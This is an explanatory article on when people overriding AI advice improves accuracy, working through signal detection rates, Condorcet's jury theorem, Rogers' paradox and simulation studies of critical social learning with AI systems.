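# Human override of AI advice in group decisions

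## What does overriding AI advice mean, and how is its value measured?

People override AI advice when they have the final say on a decision and reject an AI system's recommendation. For example, a radiologist may read a scan differently from the diagnostic software, or a content moderator may leave up a post that a classifier flagged. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) point out in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that users be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" an AI system's output. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) cautioned in a briefing on automated decisions that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

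Suppose three fact-checkers at a news agency must decide whether a video is genuine or fake, and an AI system first recommends the label "fake". The recommendation is advice because they are free to accept or reject it. If they label the video genuine, they override the advice. If they label it fake only because the AI recommended it, without testing the recommendation, they defer. If they study the shadows and the soundtrack and come to the same view as the AI, they accept the advice without deferring to it.

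Suppose the video is in fact genuine. The advice is then wrong, and accepting it is overreliance. Had the video been fake, the advice would have been right, and rejecting it would have been underreliance. With two possible labels, the cases look like this:

| Group's own view beforehand | AI advice | Result if the group accepts | Result if the group overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong (underreliance) |
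| Right | Wrong | Wrong (overreliance) | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (overreliance) | Right |

In the top and bottom rows, the group and the AI agree from the start, so a group that overrides the AI also abandons its own view. Groups do this occasionally, but most overrides come from the two middle rows, where the group and the AI initially disagree.

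### Two rates of rejection

How a group handles advice over many decisions can be described by h, the share of wrong advice it rejects, and f, the share of right advice it rejects. A perfect judge would have h = 1 and f = 0. A group that always defers has 0 for both, and a group that tosses a coin to accept or reject each recommendation has 0.5 for both.

The idea comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people distinguish signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to the oversight of AI. The theory separates discrimination ability from response bias, which a single rate would mix up. Discrimination ability is how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and it shows in the gap between h and f. Response bias is their general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality,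 and it pushes both rates up or down together. A very suspicious group will have a high h simply because it rejects nearly everything, so a high h alone is not evidence of skill.

Published values of these rates can't always be compared directly, because researchers divide by different totals. Some count all the wrong advice that people received. Others count only the wrong advice that contradicted what the person already thought. They reason that when someone has already reached the AI's answer alone, keeping it doesn't show whether they relied on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten took each approach.

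The choice of which cases to count can change the result greatly. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives full counts for a study in which 21 medical professionals read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The readers received wrong advice 252 times and rejected it 72 times, so h was 29%. But in 169 of those 252 cases, the reader had already made the same mistake as the AI. In the other 83, the reader had started with the right answer and kept it 71 times, or 86%. The definition of h given above counts all cases of wrong advice, which is necessary for calculating accuracy.

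### Better than what?

Many experiments measure only how much advice changes people's answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, a 2025 paper on language models, describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers, which requires comparing the accuracy of their final decisions with a baseline.

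The accuracy of people who receive AI advice can be compared with at least four baselines: people working alone, the AI working alone, the more accurate of those two, and a group of people who pool their judgments without AI. In the ECG study, the readers scored 59% alone and 66% with advice, while the AI scored 70% alone. A hospital without such software would correctly see the 66% as a gain of 7 points, while a hospital considering whether to let the software decide by itself would correctly see it as a loss of 4 points.

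This pattern appears across many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone, and those that did may not be typical. Still, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

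A human-AI team achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than either the humans alone or the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats this as a yes-or-no property of a particular team on a particular task and dataset, so a team that achieves it on one kind of case may not achieve it on another. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) provides an example of complementarity, in which people made stock decisions with help from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm. They scored 0.5338 on average, against 0.4842 for the better of two alternatives, people with the algorithm only and the language model with the algorithm only.

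Complementarity is a demanding standard, and a sensible one where the alternative to override is full automation. But it leaves out the fourth baseline, a group working without AI, which can be considerably more accurate than its individual members.

### Why several judgments can beat one

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the reason in 1785. Suppose that each of the three fact-checkers is right about 70% of videos, that their errors are independent, and that the majority decides. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the ways to choose which one is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such fact-checkers, it would be right 83.7% of the time.

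The gain arises because one person's mistake is outvoted unless a second person also makes it. It depends on the assumptions that the judges are competent and independent. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right just 35.2% of the time, so voting would reduce accuracy. Independence is much harder to secure than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not secure it, since people who never speak to one another may still rely on the same misleading evidence or the same training. Their errors then fall on the same cases (error correlation), and extra votes add less.

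An AI that is more accurate than each member of a group can still make the group less accurate. Suppose three fact-checkers decide by majority vote, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. By Condorcet's calculation, the group is right 78.4% of the time. If all three defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but they always cast the same vote, so the group's accuracy falls to 75%. A study that tested people one at a time would detect the individual improvement but not the group's decline.

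### The more-than-half rule

How good do overrides have to be? Start with a group that always follows the AI, and let it begin to override a share o of the recommendations. Let a be the share of those overrides that turn out right. When there are only two options, an override is right exactly when the advice was wrong, so each right override repairs an error and each wrong one creates an error. The repairs amount to oa and the new errors to o(1 − a). The change in accuracy is

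oa − o(1 − a) = o(2a − 1).

The value of overriding is positive only if a, the share of overrides that are right, is above one half. Otherwise, the group would have done at least as well by accepting all of the AI's advice.

The rule is stricter when the AI is more accurate. Let p be the share of items the AI gets right, h the share of its wrong recommendations that people reject, and f the share of its right ones that they reject. Overriding repairs a share (1 − p)h of all items and adds errors on a share pf, so it helps only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 80% of the time, people must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than nineteen times as likely. When people override at random, only a share 1 − p of their overrides will be right.

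Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 videos, and a fact-checker rejects 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations (h = 0.6) and 8 of the 80 right ones (f = 0.1). Twelve of her 20 overrides are right, and she ends with 84 correct answers. If she still rejects 12 of the wrong recommendations but now rejects 16 of the right ones, only 12 of her 28 overrides are right and she ends with 76 correct answers.

Voting can make overrides improve accuracy even when each member's own overrides would lower it. Suppose three fact-checkers each have the rates from the worse case, h = 0.6 and f = 0.2, and the group overrides the AI only when at least two of them want to. If they judge the advice independently, Condorcet's arithmetic applies to their rejections. The group's h rises to about 0.65, and its f falls to about 0.10 because two members rarely reject the same correct advice. The group's accuracy is 84.6%,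 compared with 80% for the AI alone and 76% for the AI with any one member overriding it. This result depends on independence, and three colleagues looking at the same recommendation may not have much of it.

Campagner and colleagues give counts for the ECG study and for another clinical study that falls on the opposite side of the line. In that study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with the help of a real AI tool.

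| | ECG reading | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 59% | 77% |
| AI alone | 70% | 73% |
| People with AI advice | 66% | 80% |
| Share of advice overridden (o) | 21% | 15% |
| Share of overrides that were right (a) | 41% | 74% |
| Wrong advice rejected (h) | 29% | 42% |
| Right advice rejected (f) | 17% | 5% |

The endoscopists caught fewer than half of the AI's errors, but they still outperformed the AI by 7 points because they seldom rejected correct advice.

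The more-than-half rule compares override only with deference. The endoscopists were already better than their AI, so to achieve complementarity they also had to improve on their own first answers. That required more than half of the changes they made to those answers to be right, and about 60% were. Campagner and colleagues prove the general result for teams that let a decision stand whenever the person and the AI agree. For these teams, complementarity requires only that most overrides be right if the AI is more accurate, or that most switches to the AI's answer be right if the people are more accurate.

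When there are three or more options, a group can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Overriding improves accuracy overall if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and this can happen even when fewer than half of the overrides end in the right answer.

### Three kinds of group

These measures make it possible to compare three ways a group might reach its answers. In one, members evaluate AI advice and overrule it when they find it inadequate. Collins and colleagues model a version of this called critical social learning, in which a person takes the AI's answer first and investigates for herself if it proves unsatisfactory. Such a group gains or loses o(2a − 1) relative to the AI.

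A group that defers has exactly the accuracy of the AI it follows, however many members it has and however able they are.

The accuracy of groups whose members learn only from one another is harder to estimate. The 78.4% figure applies to people who judge separately and then vote, but colleagues usually talk or look at each other's answers. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review evidence that once people can observe one another's judgments, the range of opinion narrows and collective error can rise. An experiment therefore has to measure this group directly, and few conclusions carry over from the other comparisons. If three fact-checkers reach 74% accuracy by carefully overriding an AI that is 70% accurate, they do better than they would by deferring to it, but they would do better still by voting without the AI, provided that their errors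 were independent.

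## Why can cheap answers from AI leave a population no better informed?

The calculations so far assumed that the AI's accuracy is fixed. Over months and years it can change, because much of an AI system's information comes from people who put effort into finding it out and wrote it down. If enough of them ask the AI instead of investigating, there is less new material to train it on. Decades before ChatGPT appeared, the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out the logic of this problem for animals and people who copy one another.

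*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) describes an imaginary species in which natural selection favors learning from others, but this learning doesn't make the population better off. Rogers used the species to test many scholars' assumption that if humans evolved the ability to learn from each other by natural selection, it must benefit the population.

### Rogers's model

The animals live in an environment with two possible states, and a different behaviour suits each state. An animal whose behaviour suits the current state has more offspring. In each generation, something disturbs the environment with probability u, after which both states are equally likely.

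Each animal inherits one of two ways of learning. Individual learners investigate the environment themselves and always find the right behaviour, but this takes time or energy, or puts them at risk. Rogers gives the example of a rat that learns what is edible by trying unfamiliar foods, and occasionally poisons itself. Copiers (Rogers calls them social learners) adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Copying is safe and takes little time or energy, but the behaviour may be out of date.

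How far out of date it is depends on how many others copy. Let k be the share of copiers in the population. The animal that a copier imitates may have investigated for itself, or it may have copied another animal that did, and so on back. The chance that the behaviour comes from an investigation exactly t generations ago is k^(t−1) × (1 − k). The chance that nothing has disturbed the environment since then is (1 − u)^t. Multiplying these two and adding up the results for every t gives the share of the full benefit that a copier can expect:

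(1 − k)(1 − u) / (1 − k(1 − u)).

This is close to 1 − u when copiers are rare, because nearly everyone they imitate has just investigated, and it falls to zero when everyone copies, because nobody is checking the environment any more. Individual learners get the full benefit minus the cost of investigating, whatever the value of k.

Suppose that investigating takes enough effort, and the environment is stable enough, that copiers do better than individual learners when copiers are rare. Copiers then leave more offspring and their share grows. As it grows, their information gets older and their advantage shrinks. If their share grows too large, individual learners do better and become more common again. The population settles where the two types do equally well. The success of individual learners has stayed the same throughout, so the success of copiers must have fallen to that level. The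 population's average success is therefore the same as it would have been without any copying, which is Rogers' paradox.

Rogers notes that any rule for choosing whom to copy gives the same result, provided that copying works better than investigating when few people copy, and steadily loses value as more people do, until it works worse.

"Success" here means fitness, which takes the effort of learning into account. Knowledge itself gets worse. In the case Rogers plotted, investigating uses up 90% of the benefit, and the chance of a disturbance is 80% per generation. By his formulas, about 56% of the animals copy at equilibrium, and the share behaving appropriately falls from 100% to 75%. Copiers are wrong more often, but the effort they save by not investigating is just enough to make up for it.

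### A worked example

A tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, *Model 18*, rebuilds the model in computer code with rounder numbers. Every agent has a baseline fitness of 1, and the right answer adds 1. An individual learner finds the right answer half the time and pays 0.2 for trying, so its average fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Copying is free. The environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability v = 0.9, and when it changes, every old answer becomes wrong. (The tutorial's text describes v as the chance of change, but its code and equations treat it as the chance of no change.)

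The first copier in a population of individual learners imitates someone who is right half the time, and the answer is still good nine times out of ten. Its fitness is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, so copying spreads. The tutorial's equations give these long-run averages for different shares of copiers:

| Share who copy | Share of population that is right | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner | Average fitness |
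|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 45% | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| 83% | 33% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 95% | 17% | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows the equilibrium. In the tutorial's simulation of 10,000 agents, the share of copiers stays around 80%, dropping after each change in the environment and then recovering. Average fitness returns to its starting value of 1.3, but the share of the population with the right answer falls from half to a third.

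Some copying raises average fitness, which peaks at about 1.36 when roughly 55% of agents copy, because copiers avoid the work of investigating and enough individual learners remain to keep the answers up to date. But at that point copiers still do better than individual learners, so copying keeps spreading until the gain has disappeared. Each new copier benefits but makes the shared answers slightly worse for everyone else who relies on them.

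In the example, average fitness at equilibrium is 1.3 because that is the fitness of individual learners, so the average rises only if individual learning improves. If investigating reduces fitness by 0.1 instead of 0.2, average fitness rises to 1.4, the share of copiers falls to 56%, and the share of the population that is right rises from 33% to 44%. Making copying easier or more reliable does not raise the average, because more agents then copy until the advantage is gone. The exception is a world that never changes (v = 1), where copiers take over almost completely and keep their advantage because a right answer stays right.

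### Adding an AI

Collins and colleagues added an AI to a model of this kind. They simulated 1,000 agents in a world where the right behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent that learned individually succeeded with probability 0.66, which fell to 0.627 (0.95 × 0.66) after a penalty of 0.05. Agents with the right behaviour survived each step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. When every agent learned individually, the share with the right behaviour averaged about 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93).

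Agents could then copy either another agent or an AI. At the end of each step, the AI took on the average knowledge of the whole population, so if 58% of agents were right, an agent that consulted it had a 58% chance of being right. Consulting the AI carried no penalty. The equilibrium over 200,000 steps was again about 0.58. It stayed there even when copying other agents carried a higher penalty or was less reliable, which made the AI more attractive by comparison.

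An AI like this is right 58% of the time, the same as a person picked at random. An AI that always gave the majority's answer would do better while the world was stable, because it would be right whenever more than half the population was. But after a change, it would keep giving the old answer until most people had found the new one, which could take a very long time if most of them were asking the AI. Rogers's argument would still apply as long as consulting the AI lost its value as more people relied on it.

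Knowledge stays level in this version but falls in Mesoudi's tutorial because the two models treat the penalty for investigating differently. Collins and colleagues subtract it from the chance of success, so an agent's survival depends only on whether it is right, and equal survival means equal knowledge. In the tutorial the penalty is separate, so agents can know less and be equally well off. The tutorial seems closer to the situation of someone who uses an AI to save an afternoon's work and may accept a somewhat less accurate answer in return. A population of such people would end up less well informed, even though none of them would be worse off overall.

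The result with the AI rests more on the simulations than on the algebra. The formulas in Collins and colleagues' paper would give a lone copier a success rate of about 0.99 × 0.58, compared with 0.627 for an individual learner, so copying would never spread. The general argument doesn't depend on these details, but the 0.58 comes from this particular simulation and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how well informed any real society would be.

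The argument requires people to drift towards whichever way of learning serves them better, but this needn't happen through natural selection. Such a drift is plausible where bad answers soon cause trouble, as when a recommended repair fails. Where people can't tell that their answers are out of date, they may keep copying well past the point where copying and learning for themselves serve them equally well. The population could then end up in the lower rows of the table, worse off than if copying had never been possible.

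### Choosing when to ask

Collins and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to consult the AI only when it is likely to know better. They made the AI unavailable whenever an agent could expect to do better by investigating. Agents used the AI much less, but the equilibrium did not change.

This is probably because the agents had nothing better to switch to. The AI held the population's average knowledge, and the alternative, individual learning, produces the 0.58 baseline. The agents also had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, so they could not reject a bad one.

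This fits an earlier analysis by the cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995). They found that Rogers's result holds as long as the only advantage of copying is that it saves copiers the effort of learning for themselves. Copying raises average success if it also makes individual learning easier or more accurate. For example, if animals trust their own evidence when it is clear and copy others when it isn't, those that act on their own evidence will usually be right, and those that copy them will benefit.

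Later researchers have cited the 1995 paper for seemingly opposite conclusions. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) cites it as showing that average fitness can rise when individuals switch between the two ways of learning. Collins and colleagues cite it for strategies that help the individual without helping the group. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what prompts the switch. In the AI simulation, agents compared the AI's average success with their own, which did not improve anyone's investigation. A doctor who asks an AI only about the cases she finds unclear is closer to the kind of switching that helped in Boyd and Richerson's analysis.

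### How often the AI updates

In the simulations described so far, the AI learned from the population at every step. Real systems learn less often because training is expensive. Collins and colleagues varied the chance that the AI would update at each step, in worlds with a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of change. Above a certain frequency, extra updates made almost no difference, so a developer could save money by skipping them. Below it, the population became less knowledgeable, especially in worlds that changed faster.

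An out-of-date AI did damage even though the agents in this experiment were critical social learners, who checked its answers. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the damage would be for people who never check.

### Which assumptions do current AI systems break?

The models leave out many things, including geography. Rogers let copiers imitate anyone in the population, but Rendell and colleagues placed 6,400 simulated individuals on a grid and, in some runs, let them copy and reproduce only among their neighbours. In some conditions, copying raised average fitness above that of individual learners. In others, it spread even though it pushed the average below that level, so a population that starts copying is not guaranteed to do even as well as it did before.

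The animals in Rogers's model have a single problem to solve, so one change can make all their inherited knowledge useless. Human knowledge covers many subjects, and most of it stays correct after any particular change. For example, a new tax law makes old answers about tax wrong but doesn't affect answers about anatomy.

Human knowledge also accumulates. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that people can live in the Arctic only because generations of Inuit gradually improved their clothing, snow houses and hunting methods. They compare two expeditions to King William Island, in northern Canada. Ice trapped John Franklin's well-equipped British ships there in 1846, and everyone on the expedition died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin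 clothing and hunt seals, and survived with his crew.

In Rogers's model, copying only saves someone the trouble of finding an answer they might have found alone. His animals never improve on what they copy, so the value of inherited information decays instead of building up, which Rogers listed among the model's limits. The model also assumes a single problem. General-purpose AI systems clearly break that assumption, because they give each user access to far more skills than anyone could work out alone. That makes AI answers more valuable than the model allows, but someone still has to notice when an answer has gone out of date.

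In Rogers's model, animals are born either as investigators or as copiers, whereas people do both. In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) modelled learners who look for a skilled individual to copy and investigate for themselves if they don't find one. They showed that such learners do better than pure investigators, whatever the mix of the two in the population, if this ability is a small enough burden.

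In *Model 18*, someone in a population of individual learners who looks at one other person finds a correct, current answer 45% of the time. If she investigates in the other 55% of cases, where her average gain is 0.3, her total gain is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.615, compared with 0.3 if she investigates every time. The assumption that people either copy or investigate, but never do both, was false long before AI. But dropping it helps only if people can recognise a bad answer, which the model assumes they can.

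People can now choose among many AI systems. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to three AIs. One learned from the agents who had copied on the previous step, another from those who had investigated, and the third from all agents. When agents chose their sources at random, the equilibrium was 0.578, almost the same as with no AI.

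The researchers then added an "orchestrator", a program that tracked the expected performance of every source and directed each agent on how to learn and from whom. The equilibrium rose to 0.926, even though agents could now copy only their ten nearest neighbours and one of the three AIs was always unavailable. Having several AIs made little difference until the orchestrator directed each agent to a good source. Bhatt and colleagues also show mathematically that orchestration is worthwhile only if the sources differ in performance or cost, which helps explain why choosing when to consult a single, average AI achieved nothing.

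The 0.926 is probably optimistic in practice. To know which of a thousand sources is currently reliable, someone has to keep checking which answers were right, which is the work people hoped to avoid by copying. Current AI systems trained on much the same text may also differ less from one another than their number suggests.

The most important assumption is that the AI knows only what people know, because the paradox arises only if copying eventually cuts off the supply of new information. An AI that investigates the world itself can maintain that supply even if every person copies.

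Collins and colleagues tested this by letting the AI either learn from the population or investigate for itself, and they varied how many resources its investigations used and how often they succeeded. When investigations used few resources and often succeeded, the population's knowledge improved substantially, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. When investigations often failed, the population's knowledge fell unless people were already checking. The harm was greatest when investigations used few resources, because the AI then investigated often and kept replacing what it had learned from people with its own mistakes.

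A free AI can make people better off but less accurate, even if it investigates afresh in every generation. In *Model 18*, individual learning is worth a net gain of 0.3, so people would do better by copying such an AI whenever it is right more than 30% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, everyone copies it and average fitness rises from 1.3 to 1.6. If it is right 40% of the time, everyone still copies it and fitness rises to 1.4, but only 40% of people have the right answer, compared with 50% if they had all investigated for themselves.

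Current systems break this assumption in some fields but not in others. Collins and colleagues mention systems that learn by playing against themselves or by acting in simulators, and agents that test their code with a compiler. These systems can detect a wrong answer before any person does. Web search departs less from the assumption, because people have already written much of what an AI finds there. It updates the AI's information faster than retraining would, but it doesn't replace the people who investigate. If a town's pharmacy changes its opening hours and nobody reports it, an AI that relies on the web will keep giving the old hours.

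## How does checking AI answers raise collective accuracy, and when does it fail?

Suppose someone relies on outdated pharmacy opening hours from an AI, finds the pharmacy shut, reads the new hours on the door and posts them online. The next person who asks the AI may then get the right answer. The first person copied an answer and investigated only when it failed. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) named this strategy in *Critical social learning* and proposed it as a solution to Rogers' paradox. Boyd and Richerson (1996) described an early version, in which learners investigated when they found nobody skilled to copy.

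### Copying first, investigating second

Let p_s be the chance that a copied answer is right, and p_i the chance that investigating produces the right answer. A critical social learner ends up wrong only if both fail. If the two are independent, her chance of being right is

1 − (1 − p_s)(1 − p_i).

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a person investigates only the questions it gets wrong. If she finds the right answer in 66% of those cases, her final answers are right 93% of the time. This is more accurate than relying on the AI or her own investigation alone, and she investigates only one question in five.

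She also improves what other people can copy from her. In the world of *Model 18*, where investigating works half the time and costs 0.2, a mixture of copiers and individual learners settled with 33% of the population right and an average fitness of 1.3. If everyone there is a critical social learner, the same rules give 91% right and an average fitness of 1.87. (The formula in the tutorial's appendix gives 1.85, because it lets critical learners investigate only after the world has changed.)

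Similar shares of agents investigate in each generation, about 17% in the mixed population and about 18% in the population of critical learners. But individual learners investigate whether or not a good answer is already available, while critical learners investigate only when the answer they copied has failed.

The paradox arises because copying becomes less useful as more agents do it. Critical learning instead becomes more useful as it spreads, because more of the agents being copied have already corrected their mistakes. The first critical learner in a population of individual learners has a fitness of about 1.6, which rises to 1.87 once everyone is a critical learner.

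Enquist and colleagues found that critical social learning always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure investigating. It is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone uses it, a few individuals who try something else do worse. They give three exceptions: when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment changes very quickly, and when copying takes much more effort than investigating. How often investigating succeeds makes little difference to stability. Asking an AI usually takes little effort, so the third exception will seldom apply. The first two might apply, since an AI can garble what it has learned or be out of date.

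### Overriding an AI in a simulation

Collins and colleagues used this strategy to model override. Their agents consulted an AI that held the population's average knowledge, and investigated for themselves if its answer failed. The share of agents with the right behaviour rose above the usual 0.58 whether the world had a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of changing at each step, but it rose less when the world changed very quickly.

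The formulas in the paper imply roughly how large these gains should be. Let q be the long-run share of agents who are right, and u the chance that the world changes. The AI's answer is still good with probability (1 − u)q, investigating succeeds with probability 0.627, and the simulation's survival rate adds a factor of 0.93:

q = 0.93 × [1 − (1 − (1 − u)q)(1 − 0.627)].

Solving for q gives about 0.89 when the chance of change is 1%, 0.85 when it is 10% and 0.71 when it is 50%. q falls as change becomes more likely because more of the AI's answers are out of date, so more agents have to investigate, and more than a third of those investigations fail. If every copied answer were out of date, everyone would investigate and q would return to 0.58.

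In this model, then, checking can never make the population worse informed than investigating alone. That guarantee comes from an assumption about the agents.

### What if people can't recognise a bad answer?

Agents in the model by Collins and colleagues can tell whether what they learned has worked, according to the paper's supplement. Rendell and colleagues likewise assume in their model that individuals know when a behaviour doesn't suit the environment, even though they don't know which behaviour would. In the terms used earlier, these agents reject every wrong answer (h = 1) and no right ones (f = 0).

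This is reasonable for a locked pharmacy door or a program that crashes, but much less so for a diagnosis or a legal opinion, where the consequences of a mistake may appear years later or never.

The following calculation extends the formula to people who make mistakes when they check. It doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose a person rejects a share h of the AI's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and investigates whenever she rejects. Compared with always accepting, she gains when the AI is wrong, she rejects its answer and her investigation succeeds. She loses when the AI is right, she rejects its answer and her investigation fails. Checking therefore beats copying only if

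(1 − p_s) · h · p_i > p_s · f · (1 − p_i).

Rearranged, h/f must be greater than

p_s/(1 − p_s) × (1 − p_i)/p_i.

The first fraction is the earlier threshold for decisions with two options. With many possible answers, she may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, or reject a right answer and then find it again. The second fraction accounts for both possibilities, which lowers the threshold if her investigations succeed more than half the time and raises it if they don't.

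| AI accuracy | Minimum h/f with two options | Minimum h/f if investigating succeeds 66% of the time | Minimum h/f if it succeeds 33% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.8 | 38.6 |

When there were two labels to choose from, the fact-checker who rejected 60% of the AI's wrong advice and 20% of its right advice was 76% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI alone. If the question were open and she had a 66% chance of finding the right answer after rejecting the AI's, the same rejection rates would raise accuracy from 80% to 82.5%. But if the AI were right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy from 95% to 90.5%.

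The calculation assumes that her chance of finding the answer is the same whether the AI was right or wrong, but questions the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. Suppose she succeeds on 74% of the questions an 80%-accurate AI gets right, but on only 34% of those it gets wrong. Her overall success rate is still 66%, but h must now be 3.1 times f instead of 2.1. Even if she recognised every wrong answer, she would be right 87% of the time instead of 93%. Reading the AI's answer may also lead her to repeat its mistake.

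It also assumes that she keeps whatever answer her investigation produces. Rendell and colleagues impose the same rule, so their learners sometimes replace a copied answer with a worse one. Being too suspicious would do less harm to someone who could compare the two answers and return to the first.

### Errors that come back

When the AI learns from the people who use it, it also learns the wrong answers they accept. The simulation's formulas can use the same imperfect rates, with a 1% chance of change at each step. The table uses the rates from the endoscopy and ECG studies only as examples of better and worse checking, because those clinicians did a different kind of task.

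| What everyone does | h | f | Long-run share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the AI perfectly | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Checks as well as the endoscopists | 42% | 5% | 72% |
| Investigates without the AI | – | – | 58% |
| Checks as well as the ECG readers | 29% | 17% | 55% |
| Always defers to the AI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the endoscopists' rates, the population gets most of the benefit, even though people miss more than half of the wrong answers. With the ECG readers' rates, the population is slightly less well informed than it would be without an AI, because people accept 71% of the wrong answers and pass them on.

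Which mistake is more dangerous therefore depends on where the AI's knowledge comes from. If the AI is highly accurate independently of its users, people do the most harm by rejecting right answers, because most of its answers are right. Accepting wrong answers does lasting harm if the AI depends on its users for corrections.

### Is checking worth the effort?

The agents in the override simulation check AI answers without spending any time or effort. Real checking takes time, and people may skip it even when everyone would benefit from it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) works out when people would keep checking out of self-interest.

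In this model, each fact may change between one release of an AI and the next, and the AI learns from what people write. A right answer is worth 1. People can find out the answer themselves, which always succeeds but subtracts c from their payoff, or ask the AI, which subtracts nothing. As in Rogers's model, more people ask the AI until both options have the same average payoff, which happens when the AI's accuracy has fallen to 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.70, the same as it would be without an AI.

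Now add people who ask the AI, pay a smaller cost c_v to check its answer, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. When the AI is wrong with probability c, their payoff is 1 − c_v − c². People who always find out for themselves get 1 − c. Checking is the better choice only if

c_v < c(1 − c).

When finding out the answer oneself deducts c = 0.3 from a person's payoff, the limit on the deduction for checking the AI is 0.21. If checking deducts 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. If it deducts more than 0.21, people stop checking and the paradox returns. The limit is low when c is small, because people might as well skip the AI, and when c is very large, because the AI is then wrong so often that checkers usually have to find out the answer themselves as well.

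Not everyone has to check the AI's answers. As the AI becomes more accurate, some people find it worthwhile to accept its answers unchecked. If too many do so, its accuracy falls and checking becomes worthwhile again. By Le's formulas, when 5% of facts change between releases and people write all the training text, the population settles with about 68% of people checking and the rest accepting answers unchecked.

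Le concludes that tools for verifying an answer against its source would help keep both people and future AI systems well informed. For example, a link to the relevant paragraph of a regulation could replace an hour of research with a minute of reading. But in Le's model, checks never fail and people who research an answer themselves always get it right. Le has not tested the result on real users. A check that takes little effort but misses most errors could leave people worse off than the formula suggests, because they would spend that effort and still pass the errors on.

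### When using the AI weakens its users

Critical social learning depends on people who can still investigate when the AI fails. Collins and colleagues tested what happens if relying on the AI erodes that ability. Each time an agent learned from the AI, the agent's chance of success when investigating fell by 10%, so after seven uses it was less than half its original value.

The population's knowledge settled at a lower level than when agents checked the AI without losing skill. Agents who rejected a bad answer were less able to find a better one, and because the AI learned from them, its answers got worse too.

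The table of thresholds shows that a person whose checks are imperfect needs a much higher ratio of h to f when she is worse at investigating. With an 80%-accurate AI, the required ratio rises from 2.1 to 8.1 if her success rate at investigating drops from 66% to 33%. She would have to become much better at judging answers while becoming worse at finding them, but the two abilities seem more likely to decline together. The simulation may understate the harm because its agents still recognise every bad answer even when they are worse at finding good ones.

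Collins and colleagues then let agents copy other people as well. Copying people took more effort than asking the AI but didn't reduce the agents' skill. Over time the agents turned to human teachers, and the population's knowledge stayed high. In another run, the population's knowledge started at the low level and recovered after the agents gradually stopped using the AI.

The 10% loss is assumed rather than measured. The rule doesn't let agents regain skill through practice, and the AI can't teach them to investigate better, although the paper mentions such teaching as a possible extension. Still, the simulation shows that the ability to override may need protecting even when people use it well, because each use of the AI does harm that appears only later.

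### Investigating before asking

The formula for critical social learning gives the same accuracy if a person investigates first and consults the AI only if she fails. Enquist and colleagues also modelled this order and called it "conditional social learning". If people recognise failure perfectly, the order affects only how much effort they spend.

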